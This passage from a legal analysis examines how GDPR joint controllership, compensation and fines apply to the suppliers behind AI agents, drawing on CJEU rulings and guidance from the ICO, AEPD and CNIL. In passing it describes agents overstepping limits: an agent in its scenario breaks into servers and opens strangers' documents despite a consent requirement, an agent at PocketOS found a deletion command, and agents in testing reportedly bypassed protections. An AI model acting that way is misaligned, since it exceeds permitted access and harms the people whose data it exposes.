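Once the hotel has paid the customer in full, Article 82(5) entitles it to claim back from the agency the part that corresponds to the agency's responsibility. That part is €7,000, which leaves the hotel with a loss of €3,000. If the agency is insolvent and can pay nothing, the hotel bears the whole €10,000, and the customer still keeps her money.

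| What happens | Customer's loss | Hotel's loss | Agency's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel pays, then recovers €7,000 | €0 | €3,000 | €7,000 |
| Hotel pays, agency can pay nothing | €0 | €10,000 | €0 |
| Hotel pays, agency's creditors receive 10 per cent | €0 | €9,300 | €700 |
| For comparison: proportionate liability, agency can pay nothing | €7,000 | €3,000 | €0 |

The hotel's loss in the second version is more than three times its share. This is justified because someone has to bear the loss from the agency's insolvency, and the hotel chose the agency as a partner, while the customer may never have heard of it. The hotel could also have protected itself, for example by requiring the agency to carry insurance. A contractual promise by the agency to reimburse the hotel would not help much, since the agency is insolvent.

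If the customer sues both companies together, the court may be able to divide the compensation between them straight away. Recital 146 of the GDPR's preamble allows this where national law does, provided she still receives full and effective compensation. A court could not use it to leave her with a €7,000 claim against the agency that she cannot collect.

### What the GDPR leaves open

Article 82(5) of the GDPR refers to each party's "part of responsibility for the damage" but gives no formula for measuring it, so the 70 and 30 per cent in the example are assumed. A court might give weight to who created the weakness, who could have fixed it and who had agreed to watch for it. The arrangement is relevant to the last of these, but responsibility for damage does not necessarily follow the way it divides tasks.

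Article 82 also has no rule for an insolvent party's share when more than two parties are liable. If a third company had been partly responsible for the theft, national law would determine whether that company had to cover some of the agency's unpaid €7,000. National law would also determine whether the hotel could recover anything after settling with the customer for part of her loss, because Article 82(5) gives the right of recovery to a party that has "paid full compensation".

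In the optician's case, the CJEU held that a person can claim under Article 82(1) for a refusal of access, even if the processing itself caused no damage. But Article 82(4) refers to damage "caused by processing", so if the hotel ignores a customer's request for her data, it is unclear whether she can recover all of the resulting damage from the agency. The Court did not need to decide this because the optician was a sole controller.

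### Fines

A fine penalises a party for its own infringement and does not compensate the victim. An authority can impose one even if nobody has suffered damage. The authority sets a separate fine for each party, as the Lithuanian authority did with the health centre and the app's developer, and cannot collect one party's fine from the other. Article 82(5) covers only compensation, so a fined company cannot use it to recover the fine from its partner.

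The burden of proof also differs. In *Case C-683/21* (2023), the Lithuanian case, the Court held that an authority may fine a controller only if it establishes that the controller committed the infringement intentionally or negligently. The controller need not have known that it was breaking the GDPR, as long as it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement. Its management need not have known about the conduct. In the example, the authority would have to establish the hotel's own intent or negligence. The employee's silence might be enough to establish this, but the agency's carelessness would not be.

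Controllers can, however, be fined for what their processor does on their behalf. The CJEU made exceptions where the processor acts for its own purposes, departs from the framework the controller set, or processes data in a way the controller cannot reasonably be thought to have consented to. If the hosting firm sold the customers' details to advertisers on its own initiative, the hotel and agency could not be fined for the sale on this basis.

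The maximum fine depends on the obligation breached and the size of the company. It is €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of Article 26 or the security rules, and €20 million or 4 per cent for breaches of the basic principles or of people's rights, whichever amount is higher in each case. SCL's *CJEU considers when an administrative fine can be imposed under the GDPR* (2023) adds that the calculation uses the turnover of the whole corporate group. If the hotel is independent and the agency belongs to a group with a turnover of €2 billion, the same security failure could lead to a fine of up to €10 million for the hotel and up to €40 million for the agency.

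## Which of an agent's suppliers would be joint controllers?

The Court of Justice decides who is a controller separately for each operation on personal data, so no company is simply "the controller of the agent". In the booking-firm variant of the midnight booking, a company could be a controller for one step and have no part in the next.

IMDA did not write its case for data protection law, and the answer depends on facts it leaves out. Suppose the following:

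- The GDPR applies to all the businesses.
- The model developer runs the model on its own servers, and customers cannot download it.
- The browser tool is an online service. It carries out the clicks that the model selects and keeps nothing afterwards.
- Company Y, the orchestrator, stores a memory of each customer's past tasks. It decides what to keep and for how long, and it also uses the memory to improve its agent for other clients.
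- Y gives the agent's logs to the model developer, which trains its next model on them. The booking firm never asked for this.
- While searching Z's servers for Alice's document, the agent opens documents that belong to strangers.

The table applies the Court's test to each operation. An asterisk marks a classification that a lawyer could reasonably contest.

| Operation | Model developer | Tool provider | Orchestrator (Y) | Deployer (booking firm) | User (Alice) |
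|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting Alice's details | None | None | Processor | Controller | None |
| Sending them to the model | Processor* | None | Processor* | Controller | None |
| Calling the browser tool | None | Processor | Processor* | Controller | None |
| Retrieving strangers' documents | Processor* | Processor | Joint controller* | Joint controller* | None |
| Storing memory | None | None | Joint controller* | Joint controller* | None |
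| Reusing logs for training | Controller | None | Controller* | None* | None |

The reasons for the asterisks are these:

- Sending details to the model: the developer's training determined how the model handles them, which may be enough to make it a joint controller. Y chose the model, and authorities describe the importance of that choice differently.
- Calling the browser tool: Y chose the tools that may receive customers' data. It remains a processor if the booking firm approved the list, but otherwise it may be a joint controller.
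- Retrieving strangers' documents: no person asked for this. Y and the firm are joint controllers only if releasing an agent that finds its own route to a goal counts as deciding what it does on the way. One could say the same of the developer, whose training produced the model's behaviour.
- Storing memory: Y would be a processor, and the firm the sole controller, if the firm had set the rules for the memory and Y had made no use of it for other clients.
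- Reusing logs: Y acted outside the firm's instructions, so it is a controller for handing the logs over, though not for the training itself. Fashion ID suggests that Y and the developer may even be joint controllers of the handover. The firm would share responsibility for the handover if it had agreed to it.

The table lists the firm as the sole controller of some operations. If Y or the developer turned out to be a joint controller of one of them, the firm would be a joint controller of it too.

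### The model developer

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) offers the strongest support for treating the model developer as a joint controller. It enforces the UK's own version of the GDPR, so its views do not bind anyone in the EU, but that law keeps the EU's definitions of controller and processor.

In 2024 the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* discussed "closed-access" models, which customers can use but cannot fundamentally modify. The developer chooses the training data, architecture, training settings and safety measures. The customer usually cannot change these choices and often lacks the information to understand them. The ICO concluded that the developer's choices can, to some degree, predetermine the means of processing data when a customer uses the model. It added that developer and customer often share objectives, so they are more likely to be joint controllers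 than controller and processor.

The ICO also allowed that a developer may be a processor if it acts on the instructions of a customer who can influence both purposes and means. In practice, this requires the developer to disclose enough for the customer to verify compliance. A developer may also have no role if it only made a product that others use. In one of the ICO's scenarios, a developer runs a customised model on its own cloud for a client. The developer is a processor if the client has meaningful control over the overarching decisions, and a joint controller if their purposes and means are inextricably linked.

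The ICO kept this position in December 2024 after receiving sixteen responses, five of them from the technology sector. It reported that developers accept that they are controllers while they develop a model, but not when it is later deployed. Technology companies and trade bodies mostly argued that developers have too little influence over deployment to be controllers and are processors instead. Some, including two developers, conceded that they may be joint controllers in some cases. The ICO replied that a customer may lack meaningful control over everything a closed model does with data, and that anyone assigning these roles must consider what the customer knows and what the developer lets it control.

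The developers have a good argument under the Court's test. A company that writes payroll software also predetermines how an employer will calculate wages, and this does not make it a controller of the employees' data. The Court asks whether a party influences the processing for its own purposes. A developer that answers a request, charges for it and does nothing else with the data has little purpose beyond payment. Payment was also the only goal anyone attributed to the app developer in the Lithuanian case. The ICO relies on "shared objectives" to fill this gap, but does not explain what they would be when a customer simply pays for answers. The table therefore lists the developer as a processor for this step. The ICO's view is more persuasive if the developer keeps the requests for its own uses, or withholds information the firm would need to give real instructions.

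Authorities largely agree that a supplier is a controller when it trains models on personal data for its own purposes. The ICO applied this rule to developers that improve their models with a client's data, rejecting some respondents' argument that such developers are merely processors because the client benefits too. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, takes the same approach to AI suppliers. In one of its examples, a video platform trains a recommendation system on customer data that it had collected to provide its service. The platform is the controller of this new processing because it decided both the purpose and which data to use. A supplier that adjusts somebody else's model with its own dataset for its own purpose is also a controller.

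The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, call for a case-by-case assessment of the companies that gather training data from the web. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI making the impossible possible*, a scraper that follows a developer's documented instructions is probably a processor. If the developer reuses a dataset that another party scraped independently, each generally answers for its own processing, unless they jointly decided the purposes and means.

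The CNIL's guidance covers the development of AI systems, so it does not settle who controls the data when an agent runs. But it lists the hardware and software used, and their security, among the essential means that a controller decides. By contrast, the ICO lets processors choose hardware and security arrangements, and the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 07/2020 treat the choice of particular hardware or software as a practical matter that a processor may handle. Under the CNIL's wording, Y would find it harder to argue that its choice of model was only a technical detail.

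The developer's position also changes if it releases the model for download. If Y had run a downloaded copy on its own servers, the developer would never have received Alice's details. The ICO regards companies that adopt and modify such models as separate controllers. The developer could still be a controller for publishing the model if the model itself contains personal data.

### The tool provider

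To classify tools, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, advises controllers to ask what role another company would have if the same task were done without an agent, and then to check whether the agent's components add any processing (*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, 2026).

A service that supplies only non-personal information, such as opening hours, and cannot link the request to a user has no role under data protection law. A service that receives personal data to help with the controller's task, such as storing or translating a document, is a processor. Companies that exchange data with the agent for their own business are usually separate controllers, like an insurer that receives a patient's bill from a clinic.

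The browser tool fits the description of a processor, because it handles pages that contain Alice's details and does nothing else with them. If it ran entirely on Y's machines and sent nothing back, its maker would not be processing any data. The website that sells the class needs Alice's name to run its own bookings, so it is a separate controller, just as it would be if she had typed the name herself.

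If the browser service kept a copy of every page and sold advertisers a profile of each customer, it would be a controller for that use. Y might be a joint controller with it for collecting and transmitting the data if Y had connected the service in return for a discount. Y would then be in Fashion ID's position and would not normally answer for the profiles.

A tool's role can thus change from one call to the next. apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* (2026) reports that the AEPD regards every call by an agent as a new output of data with legal weight, and that knowing the system's input and final output is not enough.

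The AEPD also classes outside suppliers of language-model services and complete agents as processors, as long as they process the data for the controller's task. It does not present joint control as the likely result for any of them, whereas the ICO does for closed models. The AEPD starts with an organisation that already has a purpose and picks an agent to achieve it, and its guide leaves out the development of models. The ICO starts with what that organisation cannot see or change. The AEPD's approach is closer to the Court's emphasis on purposes, but it works best when the agent merely replaces a clerk. Unlike a clerk, the agent that books Alice's class sends each screen to another company's model.

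### The author of a connection standard

Whoever writes a standard such as the Model Context Protocol sets rules that many companies follow when they exchange data, much as IAB Europe did for its members.

The resemblance is otherwise limited. IAB Europe also regulated what its members did with the data, whereas the protocol does not require a booking tool to receive a telephone number or set how long the tool may keep it. The protocol's specification requires implementers to obtain users' consent before exposing data to a server, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. Anyone can build a server without joining an association that could suspend them for breaking the rules.

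Anthropic, which introduced the protocol, may well have a commercial purpose, because its models become more useful as more tools connect to them. But a purpose is not enough without influence over the processing, so Anthropic would have no role in any of the six operations. The answer could change for an industry protocol that specified which customer details agents must attach to a request and excluded companies that did not comply. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) discusses two protocols for agents in online advertising, AdCP and ARTF, and an authority would have to examine their rules in the same way.

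### The orchestrator and the deployer

The booking firm is the easiest party to classify. It is a controller because it decides what the agent is for and which customer details the agent may use. It is still a controller even though Y designed the agent, because the AEPD regards choosing to process data with an agent as itself an intervention by the controller. The AEPD also expects the controller to map where the data will go and identify the role of each company that receives it.

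The agent's autonomy does not change the firm's position either. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*, the AEPD distinguishes between carrying out an operation, which an agent may do alone, and being responsible for it. The ICO's report on advertising likewise warns that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility by having an agent do the work.

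Y is harder to classify because its role depends largely on who set the agent's permissions. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* (January 2026), a chapter of its report on agentic AI, notes that many agents let whoever deploys them control which actions the agent may take and which information it may read. A deployer might, for example, allow purchases up to a certain amount and require approval above it. If the booking firm chose these settings and Y only built them into the software, Y would be a processor, as the AEPD expects of a company that supplies a complete agent as a service.

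But the firm may have licensed an agent whose permissions Y had already fixed, and told Y only that the agent should help customers book classes. In 2024 the ICO considered a consultancy that analyses the questions people type into a client's application. The ICO thinks the consultancy could be a joint controller if the client gives only high-level instructions and the consultancy uses a lot of its own judgement. An orchestrator that decides which data to collect, who will receive them and how long to keep them is making much more than day-to-day technical choices.

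Y must also have a purpose of its own, and it does, because it uses the memory to improve the agent for other clients. The firm has a purpose too, since an agent that remembers customers' preferences should bring in more bookings. The two companies' decisions therefore converge on storing the memory, although only Y is responsible as a controller for its later use of the memory for other clients. If Y had not yet used the memory for other clients but its terms reserved the right to, an authority could still treat the terms as evidence of Y's purpose, as the Court did with Russmedia's terms.

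The licence between Y and the firm may call Y a processor, but the ICO looks at who actually influences the processing, and a contract cannot override the facts. The contract is still useful evidence of what the firm instructed Y to do. What Y tells the firm also matters, because the firm cannot give meaningful instructions about data flows it does not know about. The ICO advises organisations that buy such systems to obtain evidence about data sources, purposes and controls instead of relying on labels or contractual assurances alone.

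### The private user

Under the household exemption in Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR does not apply to an individual who processes data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". This allows people to keep an address book or write to friends without complying with data protection law. Alice could add a friend's telephone number to her document and have the agent book both of them into the class without taking on a controller's obligations. She does not need the exemption for her own details, since the data are about her.

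In the Jehovah's Witnesses case, the Court held that the preachers' notes fell outside the exemption because preaching door to door extends beyond the preacher's private setting. It had earlier reached the same result for a man whose home security camera also filmed the public street. A user who told an agent to gather neighbours' details and publish them online would therefore lose the exemption. Alice would also lose it if she used the agent to book training for her employer's staff.

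Alice is not a controller, because she made no decision about the strangers' documents that the agent exposed to the public. She therefore does not need the exemption, even if one could argue that her errand stopped being private when the documents were exposed.

The exemption does not cover the companies behind the agent. Under Recital 18 of the GDPR, the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities. In IMDA's original case, which has no booking firm, Y would therefore probably be the controller for running the agent, because Y chose its permitted uses and permissions and no other business gave Y instructions. Y's terms make Alice responsible for unexpected actions, but they cannot make her the controller or release Y. The ICO also doubts that members of the public have the knowledge or skills to maintain an agent's safeguards without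 help, and sees this as a reason for suppliers to make sure the agent suits its customers and their tasks. The AEPD's guide does not cover domestic use.

### A tool that nobody chose

So far, someone at Y has selected each tool. Suppose instead that the class's website is down and the agent searches a public directory for another way to book. It finds a server listed as offering quick reservations and sends it Alice's name, telephone number and card details. Nobody at Y, the booking firm or the model developer has heard of the server or its owner. Something similar happened at PocketOS, where the agent found the deletion command on its own.

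The law firm Bristows asks who the controller is when the agent itself decides the purposes and means of processing personal data. The GDPR requires a controller to be a person or body, so the agent cannot be one, but this does not mean that one of the companies must be the controller.

A company could argue that there was no joint decision. The Court recognises common and converging decisions, but people or organisations have to take them, and nobody picked this server. Fashion ID, by contrast, picked Facebook's button and put it on its own website. The Jehovah's Witnesses Community at least knew in general terms that its members took notes about the people they visited, whereas no one here knew that the server existed. The company could add that if supplying software that can reach any service were enough, the maker of a web browser would be a joint controller with every website its users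 visit.

The opposing argument is that Y and the firm made their decision earlier, when they let the agent use whatever tools it found instead of limiting it to an approved list. They thereby decided that any service the model selected could receive customers' data. Both the European Data Protection Board and the CNIL count the categories of recipients among the essential means. Similarly, the Jehovah's Witnesses Community organised the activity in which its members wrote about strangers, although it did not choose which strangers they would write about.

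The authorities' guidance supports the second argument. The ICO accepts that developers and deployers do not fully control increasingly autonomous agents, but points out that they still decide whether to deploy them and how much risk to tolerate. The AEPD goes further, saying that unpredictability results from a lack of adequate control in particular systems and is not inherent in agents. Its remedies include catalogues of permitted services and limits on which tools an agent may call.

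For Y and the booking firm, the second argument is stronger. The comparison with a browser fails because a person using a browser chooses which site to visit, whereas Y and the firm left that choice to the agent. The first argument would also give companies a reason to control their agents less, since a firm could avoid responsibility for sending data to ten tools by allowing all tools instead of approving those ten. This is a policy argument, but the Court has repeatedly read "controller" broadly to protect people effectively. The firm supplied the purpose and allowed the open-ended search, so it should be a controller for sending Alice's details to the server. Y should be one too if it designed the agent to search freely and had its own purpose in doing so.

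This does not yet connect either company with the server's owner. If the owner invites agents to send it data and then uses the data for advertising, its position resembles Facebook's with the Like button, and joint control of the transmission is plausible. If the owner only makes the booking on the firm's behalf, it is closer to a processor. But Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract with every processor, and nobody has signed one. The agent may have accepted the server's terms by itself, which the AEPD treats as a risk rather than a solution. So the firm could breach the GDPR even if the owner handled Alice's details perfectly.

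The break-in at Z is harder still, because Y's terms forbade illegal uses and Alice had required the agent to ask first. Y and the firm can therefore say that they decided against such conduct. If a human employee had looked through the strangers' documents for her own reasons, she would be a controller in her own right under the Board's Guidelines 07/2020. The agent can't be treated as a controller, and it broke in not for reasons of its own but to complete the booking, the task for which the firm offered it.

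Y also could have intervened. The model had labelled the break-in as a high-impact step that needed consent, and Y's software carried it out anyway. That specific design choice is better evidence of influence than the fact that Y built the agent. Even so, "joint controller" is the least certain classification in the table. The Court requires a party to exert influence for its own purposes, and the strangers' documents were of no use to Y or the firm. A court might conclude that nobody determined the purposes and means of opening them, in which case the strangers would have to rely on other areas of law.

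Bristows suggests that regulators may find joint control between developers, deployers and intermediaries, and remarks that this would let them avoid answering the question. The criticism is fair if an authority simply lists everyone involved, but an authority that follows the Court has to name the decision each company took and the operation it affected.

### What the authorities have decided

As of early December 2026, no data protection authority appears to have published a decision on who controls the data that an AI agent processes. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, reports that the ICO made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute after agents had reportedly bypassed protections and reached external systems during testing. As of 8 October the enquiries were continuing, and the ICO had not imposed a penalty or found anyone in breach. Stan (2026), in *ICO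 secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". That rules out autonomy as a defence but leaves open which company has to comply.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many large technology companies for the whole EU. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026), published on 4 December, it reported that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that agents or similar tools could read. Without issuing a decision, the commission told them that this would not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it. It was particularly concerned about people who write to a user without knowing that an agent will read their messages. The statement does not name the companies or classify them as sole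 or joint controllers.

The UK's ICO is preparing more specific guidance. Its January 2026 report named the division of roles along an agent's supply chain as a new risk but did not resolve it, and *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* (Inside Privacy) notes that the report expressly states that it is not guidance. In May the ICO (2026) announced dedicated guidance on agentic AI for 2026/27, and on 8 October it opened a call for evidence. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts thirty requests for evidence, five of them on accountability. One asks what developers should tell deployers so that they can set out who is a controller and who is a processor. The call closed on 20 November, and the ICO will use the answers in its guidance and in a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The call is not binding, but the ICO will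 take the code into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026).

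## Does joint control spread responsibility too widely?

Under the Court's test, a retailer became a joint controller by putting a button on its website, and a marketplace became one by hosting someone else's advertisement. Critics, including one of the Court's advisers, object that the test makes too many parties responsible, which may leave people less protected. The Court has consistently answered that only a broad definition gives people effective and complete protection.

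### Where does it stop?

In December 2018, Michal Bobek, the Advocate General in Fashion ID, proposed that the Court of Justice of the European Union treat the retailer as a joint controller, according to the Court's press release (2018). But he also warned that if making the processing possible were enough for joint control, anyone in a "personal data chain" would become a joint controller, according to *Data subjects as data controllers* (Edwards, Finck, Veale and Zingales, Internet Policy Review, 2019).

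The Court ruled the following July. That November, Millard, Kuner and colleagues (2019) published an editorial titled *At this rate, everyone will be a [joint] controller of personal data!* In *Exploring the limits of joint control*, Rossello and Dewitte called this idea "arguably provocative, but not entirely implausible". They then considered what the test would mean for people who used contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic.

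Finck (2021), in *Cobwebs of control*, explains why the definition excludes so few parties. Almost everyone who uses a product has some purpose for using it, so the "purposes" half of the definition is nearly always met. The "means" half also excludes few parties if even marginal influence over the means is enough, such as enabling someone else's processing. The GDPR's definition uses the word "determining", and De Hert and Bouchagiar (2021), in *Fashion ID and Decisively Influencing Facebook Plugins*, note that the Court added "influence", which is vaguer and apparently broader.

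De Hert and Bouchagiar nevertheless defend the Fashion ID judgment. They read the Court's phrase "decisive influence" as a return to the idea that a controller is someone who determines, since the retailer made a real decision and answers only for what it decided. But later judgments went back to the looser wording. *Is anyone really a processor in the age of AI?* (Duhs, 2026) cites the Lithuanian case and Russmedia as recent examples of the Court asking whether a party "exerts influence".

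The doctrine limits who is responsible, but the limit is unclear. It excludes companies that merely carry or store data on request, but does not clearly exclude a business that designs part of a service and profits from how the service uses data. Many companies in a digital supply chain fit that latter description.

Bobek's own remedy was a stage-by-stage limit like the one the Court adopted. It reduces what each party answers for but not the number of parties, and some critics think it protects people too little. LSTS's *Commentary on CJEU decision in Fashion ID on European Law Blog*, a notice from a Brussels research group, reports that Mahieu and van Hoboken questioned in 2019 whether the limit would help ensure complete and effective protection. Zalnieriute and Churches, in *When a "Like" Is Not a "Like"*, doubt that "fragmented" control serves the Court's aim of leaving no gaps. Edwards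 and her co-authors, writing in Internet Policy Review before the judgment, expected the stages to be hard to predict and feared for people who do not know what a third party will do with their data.

The gap is narrow when the party responsible for the later stage is a company like Facebook, which people can identify and sue, but much wider when that party is unknown or has no money. A visitor then has no claim against the website for the later use of her data, even though the website chose the partner.

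### Does shared responsibility mean that nobody acts?

Bobek wrote that "making everyone responsible means that no-one will in fact be responsible." He expected the party with actual control to hide behind the others nominally responsible with it. De Hert and Bouchagiar, who quote this passage, warn of a "jigsaw puzzle of tiny responsibilities" if the law counts even the slightest contribution.

Mahieu, van Hoboken and Asghari, in *Responsibility for Data Protection in a Networked World* (2019), predict instead that businesses that build other companies' services into their own will value data protection much more highly after the *Wirtschaftsakademie* ruling. The ruling gives these businesses part of the duty to comply and part of the risk of enforcement. A business that could be fined for its analytics supplier's practices has a reason to ask about them, and to change supplier if the answers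 are poor.

The rules on compensation also make it difficult for the controlling party to hide behind its partners. Each responsible party may owe the victim the whole loss, so the controlling party gains nothing in her lawsuit by blaming the others. It can gain more when an authority has limited staff, because the authority may pursue the small local partner that is easier to reach. The dispute in Wirtschaftsakademie began that way, when the authority addressed its order to the education company and not to Facebook.

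There is little evidence about which prediction came true. In September 2018, three months after that judgment, Facebook published an addendum to its page terms in which it accepted primary responsibility for processing the visitor statistics. The timing suggests that the ruling against the weaker partner led Facebook to act, but the addendum does not show that Facebook treated visitors' data any differently. The spread of consent banners is even harder to interpret, because the GDPR began to apply eleven days before the judgment and websites had reason to add banners whether or not they were joint controllers.

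Companies may also have resisted the doctrine. HSF Kramer's *Joint controller relationships* summarises an article by two of the law firm's lawyers, Duc Tran and Tom Cadman, who say companies are still reluctant to accept the label and prefer to call each other controller and processor, or independent controllers. Tran and Cadman think joint control arises far more often than companies admit. If so, many joint controllers have probably never made the arrangement that Article 26 requires. This is the impression of two practising lawyers rather than a survey finding, and it doesn't establish that anyone's data became less safe.

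Mahieu and colleagues describe a practical problem that could defeat their own prediction. Examples from their earlier research on people's requests for access to their data showed that many organisations lack a clear overview of where data go, and that separate specialised units often manage the data. A company may be strongly motivated to protect data but not know which supplier to question. Bobek's prediction is therefore most plausible where the parties cannot see one another's work, while the incentive argument is stronger where one party can check another's work and switch to a different provider.

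### Duties without the power to perform them

A controller must tell people how it uses their data and, on request, give them copies, correct mistakes and erase data. Finck calls it paradoxical to impose these duties on a party with access to neither the data nor the software, because such a party cannot understand or shape the processing.

The problem can even affect the people the law protects. In Internet Policy Review, Edwards and her co-authors discuss personal data stores, which keep a person's data under her own control instead of in a company's cloud. Other companies' programs can analyse the data without taking a copy. Someone who runs such a store at home may also hold data about visitors, and could become a joint controller with the store's developers. The household exemption might not cover her, because the Court reads it narrowly.

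Chen, Edwards and colleagues, in *Who is responsible for data processing in smart homes?* (2020), make the same argument about two British research projects. Databox stores and analyses a household's data at home. Defence Against Dark Artefacts monitors the home network for abnormal behaviour, such as devices sending data to unexpected destinations. Both rely on system designers, device manufacturers, app developers and the householder. Chen and colleagues see little technical difference between switching on a device that collects data and embedding a Like button. If householders and volunteer developers fear becoming joint controllers, they may avoid technology that would make homes more private and secure.

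The usual reply is that joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility. Chen and colleagues answer that unequal shares suit dividing compensation after something has gone wrong, but are much less suited to duties that apply beforehand. For example, a court can order a developer to bear 10 per cent of a loss, but a duty such as erasing personal data cannot sensibly be divided that way.

Joint controllers can assign each duty to the party able to perform it. The developer could agree that the householder will answer requests, though a visitor could still approach the developer under Article 26(3). Two companies with lawyers can make such an agreement, but it is far harder in an open-source project, where people who have never met contribute code that anyone may reuse.

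For the owner of a small website, the objection is weaker than it first appears. In Fashion ID the Court made the website operator responsible for informing visitors and obtaining any consent needed to collect and transmit their data. The operator could do both because visitors came to its page first, and it could stop the transmission by removing the button. The objection is strong for someone who has published a component and has no access to what others do with it, because that person can do none of these things.

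A component developer may not be a controller at all. Chen and colleagues think that component developers may well fall within the Court's test, but they also note that some contributors offer only a partial technical solution and do not determine the system's overall purpose. Recital 78 of the GDPR says only that producers "should be encouraged" to consider data protection, which suggests that the legislature did not regard every producer as a controller. A small tool maker that keeps no data and has no use of its own for it should usually be outside the doctrine, though it may need legal advice to find out whether it is.

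### Who writes the arrangement?

The parties to an arrangement under Article 26 rarely have equal bargaining power. Cripps' *Do you agree with the analysis presented in the call for evidence?*, a consultation group's 2024 response to the ICO, makes this point about generative AI. Businesses that deploy a model usually have limited understanding of it and little control over how it works. The developer is likely to have settled the responsibilities in advance, leaving the business no real chance to negotiate. The response suggests that it may sometimes be better to treat the developer and the business as independent controllers.

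A joint controller has to accept the developer's standard terms if it wants the model, and calling it an independent controller would not change that. Joint control at least requires the parties to set out who does what, and prevents them from relying on their arrangement against the victim or the authority.

A powerful party may draft terms that place duties on itself, as Facebook did in its addendum. Facebook had good reason to, since page owners who feared an order like the one in Wirtschaftsakademie might otherwise have closed their pages. A model developer with few competitors and customers that depend on it has less reason to accept such duties.

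The Cripps response argues that an organisation that chooses to use AI should learn enough about the model to answer for its use, and that ignorance is no excuse. That is reasonable if the developer discloses the relevant facts. Otherwise the deployer can avoid responsibility only by refusing the product, and one small customer's refusal is unlikely to change the developer's terms.

### The cost of not knowing

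A company may have to pay for an analysis of whether it is a joint controller, even if it turns out not to be one. Privacy Laws & Business' *Navigating the increasing complexity of controller to controller terms* (2026) reports that many companies may now be re-examining their data sharing because EU courts find joint control more often. It calls the exercise "meticulous and painstaking". DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a technology trade association, complained that the EDPB's draft guidelines did not clearly distinguish joint controllers from separate controllers, or from a controller and its processor.

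Finck traces part of the difficulty to two conceptions of the controller that coexist in EU law. Under the prevailing one, marginal influence is enough to make a party a controller. The other requires meaningful influence over the technical and organisational side of the processing. A supplier that does not know which conception an authority will apply cannot easily predict whether it will count as a controller.

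The burden of joint control may also favour large companies. An editorial in the German law journal Betriebs-Berater (2019) predicted that Fashion ID would increase market concentration, because a business becomes exposed to liability when it willingly enables an outsider's processing, whereas a conglomerate can process the same data internally. The same mechanism is plausible for agents, since a company that makes its own model, orchestration software and tools has no outside partners to investigate.

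Duhs, a partner at a law firm, recommends that companies consider accepting joint control. She argues that the assessment is often less difficult than they fear and that careful work can win customers' trust. Her advice makes sense for a company that would probably count as a joint controller anyway. It makes less sense as a precaution for every company, because a controller has more duties than a processor and can be liable for a partner's failure.

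A vague threshold also makes the rules harder to evade, because a supplier could design its contract to fall just below a precise one. DIGITALEUROPE quotes the EDPB as saying that it interprets "controller" broadly to avoid gaps and prevent companies from circumventing the rules. Authorities could reduce the uncertainty without setting a precise threshold by publishing worked examples for common arrangements. The objection is therefore a stronger argument for more guidance than for a narrower test.

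### The reaction to Russmedia

The Russmedia ruling revived these objections in December 2025, because the marketplace could be liable even though it had promptly removed the advertisement. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) called the ruling controversial and concluded that platforms can no longer confidently rely on the EU's liability exemption for hosts when a user's content violates data protection law. Six years earlier, Edwards and her co-authors had observed that this exemption was in tension with making a party responsible for processing it merely enabled, without knowing that the processing was unlawful.

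Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. LexBlog's *CJEU ruling heralded as "landmark" GDPR judgment* urges caution because the case involved sensitive data and a severe breach of privacy. Cisse and O'Connell (2026), in *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?*, accept that the facts may be unique, but see little in the judgment to stop its reasoning from applying to ordinary posts on any platform. Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* adds that the terms of use that counted against Russmedia were "rather standard", and that rewriting them might not change the result.

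The disagreement is partly about two different parts of the ruling. The duty to check an advertisement before publishing it depended on the sensitive data in it, so the cautious reading is persuasive there. The finding that Russmedia was a controller depended on how it organised its site and what rights it reserved. Many other platforms do the same, so Cisse and O'Connell are more convincing on this point. The ruling therefore makes it harder to tell where joint control ends.

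But the case is also a good argument for broad responsibility. The advertiser was anonymous, and copies had spread before Russmedia removed the advertisement. Only a check before publication would have prevented the harm, and Russmedia was the only identifiable party that could have done one. Such checks could be expensive for a small marketplace. Reed Smith says the ruling could shift platforms from reacting to notices towards preventive measures, which cost money even when every advertisement is lawful.

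### Proposals for a narrower doctrine

Finck would require a minimum level of influence over the means of processing before a party became a controller. This would exempt developers who cannot affect how others use their components. The effect would depend on where the courts set the minimum. If it excluded the fan page's owner, visitors without a Facebook account could no longer hold the only party they had knowingly dealt with responsible as a controller.

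Jeroen Terstegge, a Dutch privacy lawyer whose proposal De Hert and Bouchagiar discuss, would abolish joint control. Each company would be a controller of its own part of the chain and liable only for its own conduct. A client that had properly investigated its supplier would never be liable for the supplier's mistakes.

An older case shows the appeal of this. SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, disclosed transaction data to the US Treasury without instructions from its European clients. In 2006 the EU's data protection authorities treated SWIFT and the banks as joint controllers. De Hert and Bouchagiar argue that SWIFT alone should have been the controller, because it alone decided to disclose the data. They are right that calling the control "joint" added little in that case. But Terstegge's rule would also protect the client if the supplier was insolvent, leaving the loss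 with a victim who had no opportunity to investigate anyone.

Other proposals would keep the broad test but give lighter duties to some of the parties it covers. SCL's *The Buivids Debate* proposes a "recreational controller" status for people who share information, images or videos with an unrestricted audience. They would owe a duty of care to the people shown but would be exempt from the registration and paperwork expected of a company.

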